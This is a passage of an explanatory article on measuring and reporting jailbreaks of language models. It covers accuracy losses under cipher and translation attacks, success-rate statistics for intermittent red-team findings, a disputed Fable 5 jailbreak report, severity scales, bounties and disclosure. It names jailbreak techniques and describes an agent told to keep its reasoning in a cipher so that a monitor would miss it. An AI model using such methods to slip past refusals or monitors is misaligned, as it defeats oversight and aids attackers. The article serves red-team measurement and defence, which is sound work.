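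Translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili was the only obfuscation among the eight attacks tested. It reduced the 70B model's accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition maths problems. Some other attacks, including a simple instruction to ignore the ban on maths, barely reduced accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

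Nikolić and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The tax was no smaller for the larger models, and it stayed high for most attacks.

### Newer models and harder ciphers

All of those models are now old, and most of the attacks came from academic papers. Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement at Anthropic with the 28 jailbreaks they had gathered, 19 of them ciphers. They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests and gave the altered questions to five Claude models. They also ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before it answers.

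On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking. The other models' losses were in between, and the loss shrank with each step up in capability. The table gives the accuracy of the weakest and strongest set-ups, averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 (max. thinking), plain | Opus 4.6 (max. thinking), jailbroken |
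|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning test, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four tests, its average loss was about 3.5%.

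The 7.7% average also includes nine jailbreaks that aren't ciphers, which generally reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly. If they didn't reduce it at all, the average loss for the 19 ciphers would be about 11%. A few ciphers remained hard for every model, but the stronger Claude models lost almost no accuracy on the simplest encodings, including Base64, which had sharply reduced GPT-4o's accuracy.

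Decoding explains much of the difference between models, since a model can't answer a question it has failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models on the graduate-level test and found that accuracy rose with success at decoding (a correlation of 0.79). Stronger models also know more science, which may account for part of this correlation.

This may also be why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from using larger models. If a rewriting attack drops part of the question, a better model can't recover it, whereas a cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. Neither paper tests this explanation.

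Losses were also larger on questions that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ranked the tests by how much each model's plain-text accuracy improved when it could reason before answering. The improvement averaged 1 percentage point on the biology knowledge test and 25 on the graduate-level test. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of accuracy on the first and 21.8% on the second. One possible reason is that small errors build up over several steps of reasoning.

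With only five tests, other differences between them could also produce this pattern. The cloning questions, for example, are very long. A typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally reduced accuracy more.

### Whether the tax is still a reason for comfort

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should no longer rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Previously, a risk assessment could give less weight to a cipher's success rate because the answers were likely to be poor even when the cipher got past a model's refusals.

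Their results support that advice, since a discount based on Haiku 4.5 would be far too large for Opus 4.6. The quality of the remaining help also matters more than the relative loss. In all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was more accurate on average with a jailbreak applied than the older Sonnet 4.5 was on plain questions, so an attacker could lose some of the stronger model's ability and still get better answers.

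But multiple-choice science questions are an imperfect substitute for harmful tasks. A model that can't decode anything can still guess, which hides part of the loss. The biology knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. If we count only accuracy above that level, Haiku 4.5's loss rises from 33% to 47%, while Opus 4.6's rises only from 2.3% to 3.2%. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

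The multiple-choice format also helped the models. Half of the prompting strategies used two turns and gave the answer options in plain text in the second. A model that had decoded only part of the question could use the options to work out the rest, and it only had to choose a letter. Someone who wants harmful instructions needs a long answer, possibly written in the cipher, and the model gets no options.

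Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies, such as asking the model to decode everything before answering, and reported the best result for each jailbreak on each test. This reasonably represents a determined attacker, who could practise on harmless questions with known answers. No strategy was best in more than about 20% of cases, and using a single strategy throughout would have lowered accuracy by several points on most jailbreaks. An attacker who doesn't practise would therefore probably get worse answers.

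Choosing the best of ten scores also inflates accuracy, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. The plain questions were scored the same way, so some of this inflation cancels out when the two accuracies are compared. Luck matters most on small tests. Judging by the published accuracies, the cloning test seems to have had only 33 questions, so each one changed the score by 3 percentage points. Opus 4.6's largest loss was on this test, so it is also one of the least certain.

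The experiment could also overstate the tax because a model that refused a harmless question, on the grounds that the prompt resembled a jailbreak, would get no credit for it. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out of their calculation, so the two papers' figures don't measure quite the same thing. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

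Their averages give equal weight to every jailbreak, although current filters block most of them. If an attacker needs a long, elaborate cipher to get past a filter, the answer may lose much more quality than the average.

### Longer tasks

A preliminary experiment in the same paper suggests that jailbreaks still reduce performance substantially on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a research agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, reduced its score by 40% on average, from 58.6% to about 35%. On the multiple-choice tests, jailbreaks had reduced the same model's scores by only 8% to 15%.

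At first, the agent decoded the task once and then did the rest in plain text, where a monitor could easily have detected its work. The researchers therefore instructed it to keep its reasoning, its messages to other agents and its final answer in the cipher. Reasoning and writing in a cipher is much harder than reading one. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to reason in ciphers they could translate accurately.

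Despite the instruction, the agent still wrote between about a quarter and three-quarters of its turns in plain text, depending on the jailbreak. Staying fully in cipher might have lowered its score further, while a better-designed attack might have preserved more of its ability. The 40% is therefore rough, but it suggests that some discount may still be justified when an attacker has to keep a long task encoded throughout. There is much less reason to apply one to a short question that a strong model can decode and answer in one reply.

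## How to report a red-team finding that does not always reproduce

Suppose a red team tests a model on 100 harmful requests. The team doesn't know it, but the model never answers 90 of them, answers each of another eight on 5% of attempts, and answers each of the last two on 90%. The team could correctly report any of four success rates.

| Rate | Expected result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
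| Per attempt | 2.2% | How often does an ordinary user who asks once get an answer? |
| Any of 10 | 5.2% | What share of the requests can a casual attacker get answered? |
| Any of 100 | 10.0% | What share can a persistent attacker get answered? |
| All of 10 | 0.7% | What share does the model answer so regularly that a developer can use them to check a fix? |

The per-attempt rate is the average, (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.9)/100. With ten attempts, each of the eight harder requests has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10), and the two easy ones almost certainly will. After 100 attempts, nearly all ten vulnerable requests have succeeded, and more attempts would add almost nothing. The all-of-10 rate is below 2% because even a request that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

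A team that tries each request more times can also look as if its findings are less reliable than those of another team testing the same model. If a team tries each request once, a request that succeeded has about a 75% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. With ten attempts per request, that chance falls to about 38%, and with 100 attempts to about 22%, because most of the additional successes come from harder requests.

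All four rates depend on how many easy requests the list happens to contain. With one easy request instead of two, the per-attempt rate would be 1.3%, and with three it would be 3.1%. Adding requests to the list can reduce this uncertainty, but making more attempts at the same 100 can't.

### Ten refusals and one retest

At a success rate of 5%, ten attempts in a row fail 60% of the time, so a team that stops at ten will miss about five of the eight harder requests. An upper bound shows how much a run of refusals rules out. The usual 95% bound is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

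(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 30 attempts or more, 3/n is a good approximation. Larsen recommends one to ten responses per request, depending on the temperature, but this range is meant for finding the label the model usually gets. Ten refusals are far too few to rule out a success rate that an attacker with hundreds of attempts could exploit.

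The bound on the success rate applies only to what the team repeated. If the model refuses one wording 100 times, the team still knows little about how often other wordings succeed. If it refuses 100 different requests once each, the team can bound the average success rate over similar requests, but an untested request might still succeed every time.

If a reported wording works 30% of the time, a developer who retests it once will get a refusal 70% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. The next table shows how many refusals in a row the developer needs before the chance of getting them without a fix falls below 5%.

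| Success rate before the fix | Retests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The developer rarely knows the original rate exactly. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and at 7% the developer would need 42 retests instead of nine.

Testers can also inflate the estimated success rate by including the attempt that led to the discovery. Suppose a wording that works 5% of the time works on the first try. If the tester sends it nine more times and counts all ten attempts, the measured rate will average 14.5%, nearly three times the real one. The nine new attempts alone would average 5%.

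### Telling a fix from a change or a coincidence

A long run of refusals still doesn't prove the fix worked, because the provider of a hosted model may have changed something else between the report and the retest. A developer can check by keeping the old version and alternately sending the wording to both. If the old version answers about 30% of the time and the new one refuses 20 times in a row, luck is a very unlikely explanation (0.7^20 is below 0.1%). Outside testers usually can't reach the old version, so the best they can do is record the date and time of every attempt so the developer can look up what was running.

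A fix can also block the reported wording while other wordings of the same request still work. Suppose a new filter always catches the reported wording, but one in 20 new rewordings still works every time. An attacker who tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The developer therefore needs to test rewordings that weren't used to build the fix. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass.

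Developers and researchers disagree about how far a fix can generalise. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports Google's view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but replies that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Testing a particular fix on new rewordings would show how far it generalises.

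### Four proposals for the headline figure

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how a model's failures accumulate over repeated attempts. After testing plain repetition on Llama 2 7B, they suspected that safety training had made harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. A curve of attack success against the number of attempts would show this, and readers could find the success rate for the number of attempts that concerns them. In the example at the start of this section, the curve would rise from 2.2% to 10% and then flatten.

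Such a curve takes many attempts per request, and the judge's false alarms accumulate as the attempts add up. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate both the judge's accuracy on single responses and the complete procedure, including how it picks one response out of many.

An all-of-k threshold does the opposite and keeps only requests that succeed on all k attempts. This suits a developer who wants a dependable test case. But it is a poor measure of how exposed a model is, because it drops requests that a persistent attacker could get answered. In the example, a threshold of ten would drop all eight harder requests and would usually drop the easy ones too.

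In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two figures to accompany the best result. One is variant sensitivity, which measures how far the best configuration is above the average:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

The other measure is union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. They tested both measures on 100 HarmBench requests with two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning. They used PAIR with nine combinations of instructions and number of rounds. Bijection learning teaches the model an invented cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher.

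| Attack and target | Configurations | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The full results for bijection learning on Mistral are a good reason to publish every configuration. The one that reached 81% left all 26 letters unchanged, so its "cipher" was ordinary text preceded by some examples. Among the configurations that changed any letters, the best reached only 28%. A reader who saw just the 81% would wrongly attribute it to the cipher.

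Both measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. For PAIR on Mistral, the mean is 39.7% across searches of one, two and three rounds. With only the three-round searches, the mean rises to 59.0% and variant sensitivity falls from 0.43 to 0.14. Adding configurations that hardly ever work could raise variant sensitivity again.

Union coverage has a more serious problem, because it compares many attempts with one. In the three-round searches on Mistral, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 93% of requests. The measured union was 88%, so the gain over 69% doesn't show that different instructions work on different requests. A tester would need to compare the union with three runs of the best set, which might have done as well.

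The fourth proposal is to present the finding only as an existence proof, without claiming a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teams traditionally looked for qualitative information about weaknesses and only later began to report success rates. The older approach suits a tester who has changed the wording many times without a plan, because a success rate calculated from those attempts would be hard to interpret.

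The number of attempts still matters because a developer may need to decide which failure to fix first. Without it, a report shows only that each failure is possible, whether it took two attempts or 20,000.

These proposals conflict less if the team also publishes the numbers of successes and attempts for each request and configuration. Readers can then calculate any of the rates, for any k up to the number of attempts.

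### The report that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak report led the US government to place export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic had released both on June 9, three days before the controls. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone.

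According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic had asked to review the report, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked to do that instead. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

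Whether this was a jailbreak depends on whether the two wordings made the same request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to locate them. Moussouris replied that defenders need this kind of help, that it bypassed nothing, and that trying to block it would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic called it a borderline case. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and it said the technique had got past the filters only for requests of that kind.

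None of them disputed that Fable 5 had produced the output, but they disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic named could write the same exploit demonstration. Few jailbreak reports include this useful control, although Anthropic ran it while trying to get its own model back on the market.

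Poor communication seems to have made the dispute worse. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report.

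The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic did not define a "case". If the remaining cases are a share of attempts, an attacker could get through by trying repeatedly, but if they are a fixed set of requests, repetition would not help. Anthropic added that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the rate matters less. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but it gave no number of attempts or successes to support this.

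Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic said how many times the Amazon researchers tried each wording. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* pointed out that the full technical record was also missing in another dispute over a claimed Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Rating severity instead of frequency

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and uses four criteria:

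- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Reliability affects the score only indirectly. In Anthropic's first outline of the scale, a jailbreak that needed many retries scored lower on the third criterion than one that worked on the first or second try. Under the draft, a technique also scores lower on the first criterion if many of its outputs are wrong and only an expert could tell which ones to use.

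Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They may raise it for a particularly dangerous output even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic's example is a new, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. An attacker who has found one doesn't need the jailbreak to work again, so a low success rate does little to reduce the risk.

Severity can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would rate 0. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

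In its system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". That statement covers only the top level of severity, and how reassuring it is depends on the number and kind of attempts the testers made.

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian institute's study of Claude models, is a good example of fuller reporting. It gives the number of successes and attempts behind each rate, separates attacks that the institute didn't run from those that never succeeded, and discloses that the attacking model changed between rounds. Franco also kept every judge's verdict, so others could apply a different voting rule without judging the responses again.

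An "attempt" is a single prompt in static obfuscation, but in the adaptive attack it is a complete search that may use many prompts. The success rates also don't show how often a successful wording would work again.

### What bounties and reporting forms ask for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders up to $35,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets policy-violating answers whatever the question. Participants have to show that it works on a set of harmful biology questions, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers are. One lucky answer is unlikely to qualify. The rules include no stated limit on attempts per question, however, so a technique that needs ten attempts for each one might qualify.

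0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on the share of vendors and models affected. The rest covers how many subjects the technique works on and how dangerous the outputs are. The stated criteria do not include how often the technique works on a given model. That rate could still affect the score, because a tester who makes more attempts will probably find more models "affected".

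*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found forms with anywhere from seven to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used a website, a programming interface or another product. Most forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. If a report lacks these details and the finding doesn't reproduce, the developer can't tell whether the cause is chance or a difference in the system.

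Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a standard report. Longpre and colleagues have since built a form that can send one report to several organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) reports that only a few had agreed to receive reports when the form launched in July 2026. The form can also send reports to CERT/CC, a long-established centre for software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, says the centre's experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure to affected companies where needed.

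### Whether to publish the wording

Other testers need the exact wording to repeat a finding, but an attacker can use it too. Participants in Anthropic's bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after a fix. Outsiders therefore can't check how often the jailbreak worked or whether the fix stopped it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work at AI safety research organisations, propose a compromise in which full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but the researcher could describe the finding in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. They say that Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is close to this, since it requires no such agreement and allows publication once the researcher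 has agreed the timing with the company.

For other models, researchers may have nowhere useful to send a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the responses, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity when they grade reports about their own models.

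They would prefer an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade the reports and coordinate fixes. When a finding reproduces only sometimes, the clearinghouse could also keep the exact prompt and run it the same number of times before and after a fix. The public could then learn the success rate without seeing the prompt.

### What a report should state

The table lists the minimum that a report should contain and the error that each item prevents.

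| What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The request in plain words, and whether the new wording still asks for the same thing | Counting an answer to a milder request as a jailbreak |
| The model, version, access route, settings and dates | Mistaking a provider's update for chance or for a fix |
| Successes and attempts for each request, including wordings that failed | Presenting a rare success as typical, or hiding an easy request in an average |
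| Whether each rate counts attempts or requests, and how many attempts each request got | Comparing an any-of-100 rate with a per-attempt rate |
| New repeats of the successful wording, without the attempt that discovered it | Overstating how reliably the wording works |
| The plain request, repeated the same number of times | Crediting obfuscation with what repetition achieved |
| Every configuration tried | Treating the best result as the usual one |
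| The judge, its rule for success and any check by a person | Counting false alarms and useless answers |
| What weaker models or public tools already provide | Overrating help that an attacker could get elsewhere |
| An upper bound wherever there were no successes | Taking a short run of refusals as proof of safety |
| After a fix, the number of retests and the results on new wordings and harmless requests | Mistaking a lucky refusal, or a block on one wording, for a fix |
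| Who holds the exact wording, if it is not public | Making a claim that nobody else can check |
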